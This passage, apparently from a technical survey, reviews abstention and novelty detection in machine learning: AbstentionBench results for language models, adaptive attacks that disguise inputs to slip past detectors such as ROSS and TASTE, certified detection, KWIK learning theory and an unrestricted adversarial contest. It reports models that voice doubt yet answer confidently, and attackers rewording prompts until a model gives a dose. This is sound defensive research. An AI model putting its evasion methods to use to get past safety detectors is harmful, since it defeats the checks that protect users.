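Much of the gap came from irrelevant features. Keeping only the most useful features raised the distance detector's AUROC by more than ten percentage points on average. But which features are useful depends on the novel pictures. Features that helped with one novel dataset made detection worse on two others.

One could instead train the classifier to be unsure about some novel pictures. This usually helped on other novel classes, but it reduced accuracy by more than ten percentage points on familiar objects whose appearance had changed. One could also add an extra class for "anything else". Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the extra class. It put bottles and cans in the extra class, because they resemble cups, but failed on hamsters and mice.

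When a detector flags inputs that a model of the training distribution rates as improbable, a more accurate model can make it worse at detecting novelty. Li and colleagues give a simple example. Suppose familiar inputs are numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0, and novel inputs come from one with mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. A perfect model of the familiar numbers assigns −2 and +2 the same probability, although −2 is almost certainly familiar, and its AUROC is about 0.86. If the model wrongly puts the mean very far to the left, larger numbers always look more novel, and the AUROC rises to about 0.92, the best possible. This happens because detection depends on how probable an input is under both distributions, and the model describes only the familiar one.

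### When novelty is the wrong target

The argument is convincing about novelty, but some of its evidence seems weaker when the aim is to detect ambiguity. Li and colleagues tested a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another by giving it sentence pairs from a different dataset, SNLI. At 95% coverage, the detectors missed over 95% of the novel pairs. But SNLI has the same task and the same three possible answers, so if the model answered correctly, it didn't need to stop and ask.

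Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about which rule is correct given limited data. One can estimate it by training several models and measuring how much they disagree. With enough familiar data, the models converge on the same rule and the uncertainty disappears, even though novel inputs still exist. Li and colleagues correctly conclude from this that epistemic uncertainty cannot measure novelty.

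An input is ambiguous, however, when rules that fit the data disagree about it. In their demonstration, the rival rules were all linear functions of fixed features, so more data could eliminate nearly all of them, but that doesn't show that the data had settled every question. In the tank parable, a million more photographs of Soviet tanks in sunshine would still fit both "Soviet tank" and "bright picture" equally well. If the set of rules contains both, extra data of the same kind won't remove the disagreement, but the difficulty is making sure that the set includes the right rules.

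### Questions that have no answer

Benchmarks for language models test abstention more directly. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets with over 35,000 questions that a model should not answer definitively, along with questions that it should. In one example, a user asks how much medicine to give a dog and states the dose per kilogram, but not the dog's weight. Other questions have no known answer, rest on a false premise, depend on personal opinion or recent events, or leave the user's intention unclear. For mathematics and science, Kirichenko and colleagues took ordinary problems and deleted everything before the final question.

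A model can abstain by saying it doesn't know, asking for the missing information or pointing out a false premise. The main score is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains. A model that never answered would get perfect recall, so Kirichenko and colleagues also measure precision, the share of abstentions that were appropriate. Precision was generally high.

Recall ranged from near-perfect on one set of unknowable questions to near zero on a medical dataset. Making a model larger had almost no effect. Models with extra training in reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the same models without it, even on mathematics and science. Letting models reason for longer improved their answers to answerable questions but generally made abstention worse. Telling models to be cautious improved abstention. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so these scores are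 a poor guide to current models.

Kirichenko and colleagues attribute the failures to an inability to reason about uncertainty. But they also observed models expressing doubt in their reasoning and then giving a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models' internal states reflect whether a problem is solvable, but the models often fail to abstain. If that is right, much of the problem is that models don't act on their doubt, and a detector that uses the model's internal state could do better than one that uses its answer.

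This benchmark is closer to ambiguity identification than a test with pictures of mountains is, but it measures something slightly different. In the dog example, the question lacks a fact, and nothing suggests that the training data fit two different rules about medicine. A model could learn to spot missing facts very well and still not notice when its training hadn't settled what a word or an instruction covers.

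The questions are also fixed in advance, and nobody searched for the ones on which a particular model fails to abstain. An attacker could keep rewording the question about the dog until the model named a dose, and a high average over 35,000 fixed questions doesn't measure how long that would take.

Scoring errors would also make a worst-case claim harder to support. Kirichenko and colleagues used a small language model to judge whether each response was an abstention, and its judgments matched human labels on 88% of a sample. At that rate, about 4,200 of 35,000 judgments would be wrong. Scores with that many errors may be acceptable for comparing averages, but they cannot establish that a system made no confident mistakes.

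### Two directions of attack

An attacker can raise or lower a detector's score. If the attacker makes a novel input look familiar, the system doesn't abstain and usually makes a confident mistake. Making a familiar input look novel causes the system to abstain on something it could have handled, which reduces coverage. A person then has to answer a needless query, or a vehicle stops for no reason.

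One false alarm usually does less harm than one confident mistake. But an attacker who can cause many false alarms can use up the time of the people who answer the queries. Those people may then make the detector less sensitive, so it misses more novel inputs.

Researchers have known since at least 2019 that both attacks are possible. *Better the Devil you Know* (2019) describes tests of disguised novel pictures against detectors that treat low classifier confidence as a sign of novelty. The attack only has to make the classifier confident in any one label. Up to 47.5% of the disguised pictures got past one detector. Stronger attacks may be possible, since in one of the tests even an attack that could change the pictures without limit sometimes failed.

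In *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2020) attacked both familiar and novel pictures and found that well-known detectors failed badly even when the permitted changes were very small. To fix this, they trained the classifier on attacked pictures of both kinds. In *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, Azizmalayeri and colleagues (2022) tested such defences with larger changes. They attacked the whole system end to end, so the attack took the detector into account, as an adaptive attack must.

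They also proposed a defence that trains a separate network to tell familiar pictures from novel ones while an attacker alters both. In their tests, it had a much higher AUROC under attack than earlier defences. They argue that this kind of training needs examples of novel inputs. The difficulty Li and colleagues describe therefore remains, because future novel inputs may look nothing like those examples.

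### A smoothed score under attack

Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, propose a defence called ROSS that needs no retraining. It can be added to any detector that gives familiar inputs high scores. ROSS makes 25 copies of a picture, adds random noise to each and scores all of them. It takes the median score, M, and a measure of how much the scores vary, D (the median distance from M). The idea is that scores should be stable around familiar pictures and erratic around novel ones. The final score is

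min(T, M) + max(0, M − T) · (1 + λ/D),

where T is a threshold that about 95% of familiar pictures exceed and λ sets the size of the bonus for stability. A picture whose median is below T gets no bonus, because some very unfamiliar pictures have scores that are stable but low.

The following AUROCs are for a CIFAR-10 classifier, averaged over the novel datasets. GEN is an ordinary uncertainty-based score. PRO is an earlier defence that perturbs each picture to lower its score. An attack of size 2/255 can change each colour value by at most 2 on a scale of 0 to 255.

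| Detector | Attack | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEN | Novel made to look familiar | 0.57 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| GEN | Familiar made to look novel | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| GEN with PRO | Novel made to look familiar | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.11 |
| GEN with PRO | Familiar made to look novel | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| GEN with ROSS | Novel made to look familiar | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| GEN with ROSS | Familiar made to look novel | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

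An AUROC of 0.04 is much worse than guessing, because it means a disguised novel picture looks more familiar than a real familiar picture about 96% of the time. Even with PRO, GEN resists attacks that cause false alarms much better than it resists disguises. If confident mistakes are the greater danger, GEN is weaker against the more dangerous attack. ROSS gives similar protection against both kinds of attack.

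GEN with ROSS has an AUROC of 0.85 without an attack, so an attack of size 8/255 reduces it almost to guessing. The defence also lowers performance when there is no attack. With a quarter of the noise, the AUROC is 0.91 without an attack, but it falls to 0.19 when novel pictures are disguised at 8/255. With two and a half times the noise, it is 0.59 before the attack and 0.50 after. The drop from 0.91 to 0.85 means that the detector wrongly ranks 15% of random pairs of one novel and one familiar picture, instead of 9%, though Stoica and colleagues describe the loss at their chosen setting as minimal.

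The attacks in the table used only the gradient of the underlying score, GEN, and not ROSS's noisy copies or stability bonus, so they were not adaptive against ROSS. An attacker who knew the formula would look for a disguise that scores high and is stable, since a small D makes the bonus large.

Stoica and colleagues also ran a smaller test that targeted ROSS itself, with 5 noisy copies and changes of up to 4/255. This attack was weaker than the one that ignored ROSS: the AUROC was about 3 percentage points higher. They argue that averaging over random noise gives an unreliable gradient, so attacking the underlying score is often the best strategy. That may well be true of the attack they tried, but when an attack that takes the defense into account does worse than one that ignores it, it can usually be improved. The figures for ROSS are therefore best read as upper limits on its robustness.

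### When the attacker ignores the detector

Kozyra and Reinert (2026), in *TASTE*, take a different approach, which is to flag changes only if they matter to the model. Their score for an input x is

Δf(x) + ∇log p(x) · ∇f(x).

Here f is the model's output, such as the probability of the label it chose, and p is an estimate of the training distribution. ∇f is the direction in which small changes to the input affect the output most, and ∇log p is the direction in which the input becomes more typical. The score is large when these directions line up. Δf measures how the output curves, and including it makes the average score zero on familiar data if p is exact.

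In a small experiment, a network learned to calculate x₂ − x₁ from two numbers. Adding the same amount to both numbers made the input very unusual but left the right answer unchanged, and the TASTE score hardly moved. When one number rose and the other fell, the network's error and the size of the score both increased.

This resembles the rule that a system should ask only when necessary, but it measures what is relevant to the rule the model has learned. For example, the happy figures in the training data might all be human, and the model might learn to detect only smiles. A switch to smiling animatronics would then register only if it also changed the features the model uses, even though the operators care a great deal about whether the figures are human.

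Kozyra and Reinert tested TASTE on pictures attacked to fool the classifier, not TASTE itself. Carlini and Wagner would call this a zero-knowledge attacker. The task was to tell attacked pictures from ordinary ones, so there is no AUROC "before the attack" to compare. With AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, TASTE's AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 0.48 for changes of up to 2/255, 0.65 for 4/255 and 0.86 for 8/255. The AUROC of a detector that relies on the classifier's confidence fell from 0.50 to 0.28 to 0.16, probably because stronger attacks made the classifier more confident in the wrong label.

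TASTE does well against large changes to an input, but the attacker decides how large they are. With changes of 2/255, TASTE did no better than guessing against one common attack, and its AUROC against another was 0.43. An attacker who didn't know about TASTE could evade it by accident, as long as the smaller change still fooled the classifier. A test that targets TASTE would probably give lower figures, since TASTE relies on gradients that an attacker with full access can also compute.

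These results also depend on what counts as novel. Chen and colleagues count a familiar picture with a tiny change as familiar, so a good novelty detector should let it through and the classifier should label it correctly. Kozyra and Reinert want the detector to flag it. Either policy prevents a confident mistake if it works, but a detector that follows one will score badly on a benchmark built for the other.

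### Proving that no small change works

Because a failed attack doesn't rule out a disguise, certified detection replaces the search with a proof. Let S(x) be a detector's novelty score. The evaluator chooses a size ε and considers every picture x′ that differs from x by at most ε in each colour value. A certificate is a number L, calculated from the network itself, with

L ≤ S(x′) for every such x′.

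If L is above the threshold for abstaining, every picture in that neighbourhood will be flagged, no matter how clever the attacker is or how long he searches.

One way to calculate L is to pass ranges through the network instead of single numbers. Suppose a unit calculates 2a − 3b, where a is between 0.4 and 0.6 and b is between 0.3 and 0.5. Its result must lie between 0.8 − 1.5 = −0.7 and 1.2 − 0.9 = 0.3. If the next step replaces negative numbers with zero, the range becomes 0 to 0.3, and the calculation continues through the following layers. The ranges always include every value the units can take. But the method ignores that many units depend on the same pixels, so the ranges tend to become far too wide, and the final bound is usually useless for an ordinary deep network.

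Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, therefore trained a classifier to keep the proven upper limit on its confidence low throughout the neighbourhood of each novel training picture. This pushes the network towards functions that are easy to bound, which may not be the ones that classify best. They considered the loss of accuracy modest, but in a 2022 paper, *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, they described the earlier method as hard to train and a significant limit on accuracy.

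The 2022 design leaves the ordinary classifier alone and adds a small detector that is easy to bound. If q(x) is the detector's estimate that a picture is familiar, c(y, x) is the classifier's confidence in label y, and there are K labels, the combined confidence is

q(x) · c(y, x) + (1 − q(x))/K.

Suppose there are ten labels and a proof that q stays below 0.1 throughout a neighbourhood. Even if an attacker raises the classifier's confidence to 1, the combined confidence cannot exceed 0.1 + 0.9/10 = 0.19. Accuracy hardly suffers, because the second term is the same for every label and doesn't change which label ranks first. But the guarantee is limited by the small detector, which has to be simple enough to bound and may therefore recognise less.

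Smoothing can also give a provable limit on how much an attacker can change a score. *Detection as Regression* (Chiang, Curry and colleagues, 2020) bounds how far the median score over noisy copies of a picture can move. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the attacker moves the picture a total distance r, the new median must lie between the Φ(−r/σ) and Φ(r/σ) percentiles of the original noisy scores, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. When r equals σ, these are the 16th and 84th percentiles, which could be a useful bound.

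The attacks on ROSS are too large for this bound to be useful. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values, and changing each by 2/255 moves the picture a Euclidean distance of about 0.43. If σ is 0.1 on the same scale, the percentiles are roughly 0.0007 and 99.9993, so the bound allows almost any score that occurs. 25 copies are also too few to estimate such extreme percentiles. Stoica and colleagues therefore claim only empirical resistance for their median.

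Each certificate of this kind applies to the neighbourhood of one picture. If an evaluator certifies 9,000 of 10,000 novel test pictures, the guarantee holds in the worst case within each of those 9,000 neighbourhoods. But the 90% certification rate is still an average over pictures that nobody chose in order to cause a failure, and an attacker can start from one of the 1,000 uncertified pictures.

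The attacker can also start from a novel picture that isn't in the test set. Moving a photograph a few pixels to the left, or photographing the same object from another angle, usually changes many colour values by more than 8/255, which takes the picture outside the original neighbourhood. The system can calculate a new certificate for each picture it receives, but that certificate covers small changes to the picture and doesn't establish whether the picture is novel. If the detector already mistakes a new kind of object for a familiar one, the attacker may not need to alter the picture at all.

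## What can theory guarantee for a system that may answer "I don't know"?

KWIK learning offers a guarantee for every input an attacker could choose, including small changes to one picture and inputs that look nothing like the training data. The guarantee assumes that the right rule is among those the system considers. Later results allow some mistakes in order to cover richer sets of rules.

### What KWIK learning demands

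Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, describe learning as a repeated exchange. The learner starts with a set H of candidate rules. An adversary secretly picks the true rule from H and then presents inputs one at a time, in any order he likes. The learner either answers or says "I don't know", and it sees the correct answer only when it says "I don't know". It has to meet two conditions:

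- Every answer it gives must be within ε of the correct one. A single worse answer makes the whole run a failure, and the probability of a failed run must be at most δ.
- The number of times it says "I don't know" must stay within a limit that depends on ε, δ and the set of rules, but not on how many inputs arrive.

When the answers are simple labels and the human who supplies them is always right, the first condition means that the learner makes no mistakes. The second condition rules out a learner that avoids mistakes by asking about everything.

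Neither condition depends on where the inputs come from, so the guarantee still holds if the inputs depend on the system's own behaviour, for example when an army repaints its tanks after the classifier is deployed.

### Four rules for telling tanks apart

Suppose that every Soviet tank in the training photographs has a Soviet hull and Soviet paint, stands in sunshine and points its gun to the left, while every American tank differs in all four respects. A simple rule based on any one of these features then fits the photographs perfectly. The hull rule is the right one, but the photographs don't distinguish it from the other three.

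Li, Littman and Walsh give an enumeration algorithm for such cases. The learner keeps a list of the rules that fit everything it has seen. If all of them give a new picture the same label, it answers with that label. If they disagree, it asks a human and removes every rule that gave the wrong label. In this run it asks as often as it ever could:

| New picture | Hull rule | Paint rule | Light rule | Gun rule | Human's label |
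|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American tank in sunshine, gun to the right | American | American | **Soviet** | American | American |
| American tank under cloud, gun to the left | American | American | removed | **Soviet** | American |
| Soviet hull in American paint, under cloud, gun to the right | Soviet | **American** | removed | removed | Soviet |

Each question removes at least one rule, because the learner asks only when the remaining rules disagree. No question removes the hull rule, because it is right. With four rules, the learner can ask at most three questions before only the hull rule is left. In general, the limit is |H| − 1. The learner never makes a mistake, because it answers only when all the remaining rules agree, and the right rule is always one of them.

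An attacker who knows all this can choose the pictures and their order but cannot cause a mistake or a fourth question. If he showed the third picture first, one question would remove three rules.

The learner also doesn't ask about every new kind of picture. After the first question, it correctly labels a Soviet tank in its own paint under a cloudy sky with its gun to the left, although no training photograph shows one. The picture is novel, but it is no longer ambiguous because the answer to that question eliminated the light rule.

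All of this requires the human to be right every time. If he mislabels the third picture as American, the learner removes the hull rule and keeps the paint rule. From then on, it labels every Soviet tank in American paint as American without asking.

Noisy answers require many more questions. To estimate a single probability to within ε, with at most a δ chance of a larger error, Li, Littman and Walsh's method needs (1/2ε²) · ln(2/δ) observations. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is 185 observations of the same input.

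### When the right rule is missing

Now suppose the hull rule was never on the list. The first two pictures remove the light rule and the gun rule as before, which leaves only the paint rule. The learner then labels the third picture, the Soviet tank in American paint, as American without asking. It will repeat this mistake on every such tank, because it sees correct labels only when it asks, and with only one rule left, it never asks.

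Li, Littman and Walsh require the limit on questions to hold even when the true rule is outside the set, and they note that the answers need not be accurate in that case. The learner then stops asking questions and makes mistakes, rather than becoming more cautious.

The algorithm checks for a missing rule: if the list ever becomes empty, the true rule cannot have been on it. But with only two labels, the list can't become empty, because the learner asks only when some remaining rules give "Soviet" and others give "American", so at least one rule survives either answer. With a third label, such as "British", the human could give an answer that no remaining rule predicted, which would empty the list.

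A system could also ask about a random sample of the pictures on which its rules agree. This would probably expose a frequent mistake, but it could miss a disguise that an attacker doesn't use until he needs it.

The assumption that the true rule is in the set is called realizability. Taylor and colleagues name it as one of two obstacles to using KWIK learning in highly capable systems. They want a learner to detect when the world contains patterns that none of its rules can model well, and to flag the predictions that may be wrong as a result. Li, Littman and Walsh left learning without this assumption as an open problem.

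In *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning*, Szita and Szepesvári (2011) studied a version in which even the learner's best rule may be somewhat inaccurate. They showed that an efficient learner of this kind still leads to an efficient algorithm for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by acting, but that learning could be "substantially slower", even on simple problems. According to Taylor and colleagues, the number of labels the human must provide may grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, even for linear rules. An exact linear rule in 20 dimensions takes at most 20 labels if there is no noise, whereas a number that doubled with each dimension would reach about a million.

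Allowing for small inaccuracies wouldn't save the tank learner anyway. The paint rule is not slightly off about a disguised tank, but completely wrong.

Taylor and colleagues also suggest a system that maintains a joint probability distribution over the answers to all possible questions, instead of a list of rules. Useful guarantees might then be possible if the distribution contained "a grain of truth", meaning that it was a mixture with a good distribution as one component. That might be easier to arrange than an exactly right rule, but someone would still have to ensure that the mixture included a good distribution. Reasoning with the full distribution would be intractable, so the system would need good approximations.

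### Richer rules can take far more questions

The other obstacle Taylor and colleagues name is that efficient KWIK algorithms exist only for simple sets of rules, such as small finite sets and linear rules in few dimensions.

The method works best on linear rules. Li, Littman and Walsh imagine an agent that travels through a network in which each link has three known features and a cost, which is a weighted sum of the features. The agent doesn't know the weights. It has seen that a link with features [1, 1, 1] costs 3 and one with [1, 0, 0] costs 1. A link with features [0, 1, 1] is new, but the agent can work out by subtraction that it must cost 2, whatever the weights are. A link with features [0, 0, 1] could have any cost, so the agent needs to try it.

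Ordinary regression might assign each feature a weight of 1, which fits both observations. The agent would then keep taking the same route and never discover that the untried link is free. A KWIK learner needs at most one question per feature. With noisy observations, the limit on questions grows roughly as d³/ε⁴ for d features and a permitted error of ε, so halving the permitted error multiplies the limit by 16.

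Other sets of rules sound just as simple but take an enormous number of questions. Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum (2010), in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, give an example in which the learner has to find the one positive input among 2ⁿ. A learner that may never be wrong has to ask about each input it hasn't seen, because any of them could be the positive one. For n = 20, this can take 1,048,575 questions. But a learner that may make one mistake needs no questions. It answers "negative" until it is wrong, and that mistake identifies the positive input.

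This is a very bad trade-off if the positive input is the dangerous one, such as a trigger that someone has hidden in a model, because the learner's single mistake is then the only one that matters.

Sayedi and colleagues worked out the exchange rate between mistakes and questions for any finite set of rules. If the learner may make k mistakes, it needs at most (k + 1) · |H|^(1/(k+1)) questions. For a million rules, the limits are:

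| Mistakes allowed | Most questions needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 999,999 |
| 1 | 2,000 |
| 2 | 300 |
| 5 | 60 |
| 20 | 0 |

With one mistake allowed, the learner counts how many of the remaining rules give each label. If fewer than 1,000 rules are in the minority, the learner gives the majority's label. If that label is wrong, fewer than 1,000 rules remain, and the learner can finish with the enumeration algorithm. If at least 1,000 rules are in the minority, the learner asks, and the answer removes at least 1,000 rules. It can therefore ask at most 1,000 questions before its mistake and fewer than 1,000 afterwards.

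Counting the rules takes too long when there are very many, though Sayedi and colleagues found fast algorithms for some particular sets of rules. Allowing a mistake cuts the number of questions from 999,999 to 2,000. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad the mistake could be, which the attacker can influence by choosing the inputs.

### Infinitely many rules

Many useful sets of rules are infinite, and allowing a few mistakes may not help with them. Suppose inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the correct rule labels an input positive if it is above some unknown threshold. The learner knows that 0.2 is negative and 0.8 is positive. An attacker sends 0.5. Whatever the correct label is, there is still a gap where the threshold could be, and the attacker can send another number from that gap. This can continue forever, so the learner will never finish if it says "I don't know" each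 time, and it can be wrong every time if it always gives a label.

Random inputs are much easier. After n random inputs, the next one falls in the gap only if it is the closest to the threshold on its side. At most two of the n + 1 inputs can be the closest on their side, so the chance is at most 2/(n + 1). Over 10,000 random inputs, the learner asks fewer than 20 questions on average.

Theorists measure the richness of a set of rules by its VC dimension, the largest number of inputs to which the rules can give every combination of labels. Thresholds have a VC dimension of 1, because no threshold makes the lower of two numbers positive and the higher one negative. On random inputs, the number of mistakes depends on the VC dimension and can be small even when the set of rules is infinite. Two later results recover part of this benefit when an attacker chooses some or all of the inputs.

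### Judging a whole batch at once

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) lets the attacker choose every test input. The learner first trains a classifier h on n labelled examples from an ordinary distribution. The attacker then picks any n test inputs, knowing the distribution, the correct labelling rule, the training examples, h and the learner's algorithm. The learner sees all the test inputs together, without labels, and decides which to answer.

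The detector has to see the inputs together because an attacker who finds one input it misjudges can submit that input repeatedly. A detector that judges each input separately will let every copy through, but in a batch the copies form a suspicious cluster.

Their algorithm, Rejectron, searches for a rule that agrees with h on the training examples but disagrees with it on many of the test inputs. It abstains on every test input where the two disagree, and repeats the search until it can't find another such rule. This is very close to looking for inductive ambiguity. If h classifies tanks by the light and the batch contains many American tanks in sunshine, the hull rule fits the training data and disagrees with h about all of them, so Rejectron abstains. If the batch contains only one such tank among thousands of ordinary ones, the two rules may disagree on too few inputs for Rejectron to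 abstain, and h may misclassify that tank.

The guarantee limits the share of test inputs that the learner answers wrongly plus the share of ordinary inputs on which it would abstain. When the test inputs come from any other distribution, this sum is at most about √(d/n), ignoring constants and logarithms, where d is the VC dimension and n is the number of training examples. For d = 10 and n = 100,000, that is 1%, compared with d/n, or 0.01%, when test and training inputs come from the same distribution. Goldwasser and colleagues prove similar guarantees against an attacker who knows everything. They also prove that no learner can improve on √(d/n) in general.

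Before this, nobody had a guarantee of this kind, even for rules as simple as intervals on a line. The guarantee holds for any batch the attacker chooses, but it limits only the average rate of confident mistakes within the batch. A rate of 1% still permits 100 such mistakes in a batch of 10,000, and an attacker may need only one.

The guarantee also doesn't limit how many test inputs the learner rejects. If the test inputs are nothing like the training data, the learner may reject all of them, which could well be correct. The guarantee also requires that the right rule belong to the set and stay the same between training and testing. If the best available rule is wrong on a share η of both kinds of input, no learner can guarantee a total much below √η, which is about 10% for η = 1%, again ignoring constants.

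Goldwasser and colleagues tried the idea on handwritten letters. They trained a classifier on lower-case letters, found test letters it got wrong and repeated these many times. In another test, they mixed in capitals. A variant of Rejectron that needs no training labels achieved high accuracy and mostly rejected the repeated letters or the capitals. They suggest that a website screening for offensive pictures could run such a check overnight on each day's images. The check is less useful for a system that has to act on each input as it arrives.

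### Attacks inserted into a stream

Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*, study inputs that arrive one at a time for T steps instead of in a batch. Ordinary inputs come from a fixed distribution, but the attacker may insert an input of their choice at any step. The learner answers or abstains, and sees the correct label either way. Its error is the number of mistakes on all inputs plus the number of abstentions on ordinary inputs. Abstentions on the attacker's inputs don't count, but the learner isn't told which inputs those are.

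If the learner knows the distribution of ordinary inputs, Goel and colleagues' algorithm can keep the error to the order of d² log T, however many inputs the attacker inserts.

The threshold example shows how this is possible. The learner can calculate the probability that an ordinary input falls in the gap. When an input lands there, its label determines which part of the gap remains. The learner predicts the label that would leave the more probable part, so each mistake at least halves the gap's probability. After 20 mistakes, that probability is below one in a million. The learner then abstains on everything in the gap, so the attacker can no longer cause mistakes by sending numbers from it. Over a million steps, this should make the learner abstain on fewer than one ordinary input on average.

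For richer sets of rules, Goel and colleagues track the probability that the remaining rules can still label k random ordinary inputs in every possible way. When k is 1, this is the probability that an ordinary input is ambiguous. The learner answers when it would learn a lot from a mistake, and abstains when it is uncertain and would learn little.

Knowing the distribution is a strong assumption. Without that assumption, Goel and colleagues achieve an error of order √(T log T) for sets with a VC dimension of 1. Over a million steps, that is about 3,700, compared with about 14 for a learner that knows the distribution, ignoring constants. They also have a result for rectangle-shaped rules, but not for every set with a finite VC dimension. The learner in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (2026) estimates the same probabilities from a sample. As long as ordinary inputs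 are still fairly likely to be ambiguous, it abstains on an input if at least 90% of the estimated probability would remain whichever label was correct.

These learners learn partly from their mistakes. That seems fine for a spam filter, where 20 mistakes in a million messages would be excellent. It is much less acceptable where a single mistake is catastrophic, because an attacker can choose the inputs on which the learner guesses, and the correct label would arrive too late to prevent the harm. KWIK learning protects against this, but only for sets of rules simple enough that the learner eventually stops answering "I don't know".

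### Turning a detector into a classifier

Most published detectors come with no guarantee of this kind, but theory can still help people judge the claims made for them. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) proves that any detector that withstands changes of size ε to a picture can be converted into a classifier that withstands changes of size ε/2 and never abstains.

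Call a detector robust on an ordinary picture x if it labels x correctly and, for every picture within distance ε of x, either gives the same correct label or abstains. Now suppose an attacker changes x into x̂, moving it by at most ε/2. The new classifier works as follows:

1. Run the detector on x̂. If it gives a label, return that label.
2. If it abstains, search all the pictures within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts. Call it x′ and return its label.
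3. If there is no such picture, guess.

If the detector is robust on x, the classifier always returns the right label. In step 1, x̂ is within ε of x, so any label the detector gives must be correct. In step 2, the search always finds a picture that the detector accepts, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts it. The classifier therefore never reaches step 3. If the search finds a different picture x′, then x′ is within ε/2 of x̂, which is within ε/2 of x, so x′ is within ε of x by the triangle inequality. Since the detector accepted x′, the label it gives x′ must also be correct.

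The new classifier therefore withstands attacks of size ε/2 on at least as many pictures as the detector withstands attacks of size ε. Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes, which can correct half as many errors as they can detect.

This classifier is impractical because step 2 takes too long. If each of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 picture may change by up to 4/255, each can take up to nine values, so there are up to 9^3,072 pictures to try. Gradient descent might find an accepted picture without trying them all, but it isn't guaranteed to for a deep network.

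Conversely, one can turn a classifier that withstands changes of size ε/2 into a slow detector for changes of size ε. The detector abstains whenever some picture within ε/2 of the input gets a different label, but it may reject more of the ordinary pictures.

### Claims that prove too much

The reduction is still useful as a check on published claims. Tramèr took 14 published detectors and calculated how robust a classifier each claim implied. For 12 of them, the implied classifier was far more robust than the best one anyone had built.

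One detector for CIFAR-10, for example, was reported to handle 75% of pictures correctly under attacks of size 2.9, measured as Euclidean distance. That result would imply a classifier with 75% accuracy under attacks of half that size, 1.45, where the best existing classifier had 30%. Another detector was claimed to work well on handwritten digits against changes of up to 8.9. The average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class is much smaller than that, so an attacker could have replaced one digit with another.

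These claims arose mainly because most of the designers had not tested against adaptive attacks. Researchers later broke many of the 14 with stronger attacks.

The reduction doesn't prove any of the claims false, because the classifier it implies is too slow to use, and a slow classifier may well be more robust than a fast one. Tramèr acknowledges that nobody knows whether this is so, but cites evidence that robust classifiers lack data rather than computing power. The reduction needs no extra training data, so the implied classifier would still be a major breakthrough, and none of the designers had claimed such a breakthrough.

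Certified defences fit the theory closely. The best certified classifier had a proven accuracy of 39% for changes of up to 4/255, and a certified detector had 37% for changes of up to 8/255. This is good evidence that the option to abstain lets a system withstand attacks about twice as large, at least with the techniques of the time.

### Ambiguity that isn't a small change

The proof needs a measure of distance that obeys the triangle inequality, and some realistic attacks can't be described by one. Tramèr gives the example of adversarial patches, where the attacker may change one small area of a picture by any amount. Tyres on the wings of a bomber are more like patches than like a faint change to every pixel. If the attacker changes the top left corner and the search then changes the bottom right, each change fits in a small patch, but no small patch covers both.

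The proof also requires an ordinary picture nearby that the detector accepts and labels correctly, and an ambiguous input may not have one. If the training data contain no American tanks in sunshine, a detector should abstain on a photograph of one and probably on everything close to it. The search in step 2 then finds nothing, and the classifier has to guess.

So the reduction gives no reason to think that noticing an ambiguity is as hard as resolving it. In the tank example with four rules, the learner only has to compare four labels to notice an ambiguity, but it cannot resolve the ambiguity from the training photographs alone, because they fit all four rules equally well. The hard part is getting the right rule onto the list, and none of these theorems shows how to do that for a large neural network.

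## What did a contest for classifiers that never make a confident mistake show?

Even when no theorem covers a classifier, one can offer money to anyone who finds a mistake in it. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest of this kind. Defenders would submit image classifiers that could abstain, and attackers would look for a picture that made one of them give a confident wrong answer. A single such picture would break the defence. The organisers, most of whom worked at Google, published detailed rules and ran a warm-up against fixed attacks, but there is no sign in the project's public records that the contest itself began.

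### The rules

The classifier sees a picture and answers "bird" or "bicycle", or abstains. People find this trivial, and ordinary classifiers can do it perfectly on randomly sampled pictures, so a mistake is hard to excuse. Brown and colleagues also wanted a task that hand-written code couldn't solve, because they were interested in machine learning.

Attackers may submit any picture of a bird or a bicycle. Brown and Olsson (2018), in *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, mention photographs, 3D renderings, composites and the output of generative models. A defence therefore cannot win just by withstanding small changes to known pictures. Brown and colleagues estimate that such changes to ImageNet's test pictures reach only about 1 in 10^4494 of all possible pictures, though their formula gives about 1 in 10^47,354. Neither number means much, since nearly all possible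 pictures are static, but a new photograph of a bird will almost certainly differ from every test picture by more than a small change.

Attackers also get the trained model and all the code, so they can tailor their attacks to each defence. The code has to be readable and process at least one picture a minute on a single graphics processor. The speed requirement would exclude Tramèr's classifier, which searches an astronomical number of nearby pictures.

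The organisers require a defence to label at least 80% of a private set of ordinary pictures correctly, which excludes classifiers that always abstain. The defence may abstain on the rest. The set is private so that nobody can memorise it. A new defence must also withstand every picture that attackers have previously submitted, which stops people from re-entering a broken defence with trivial changes.

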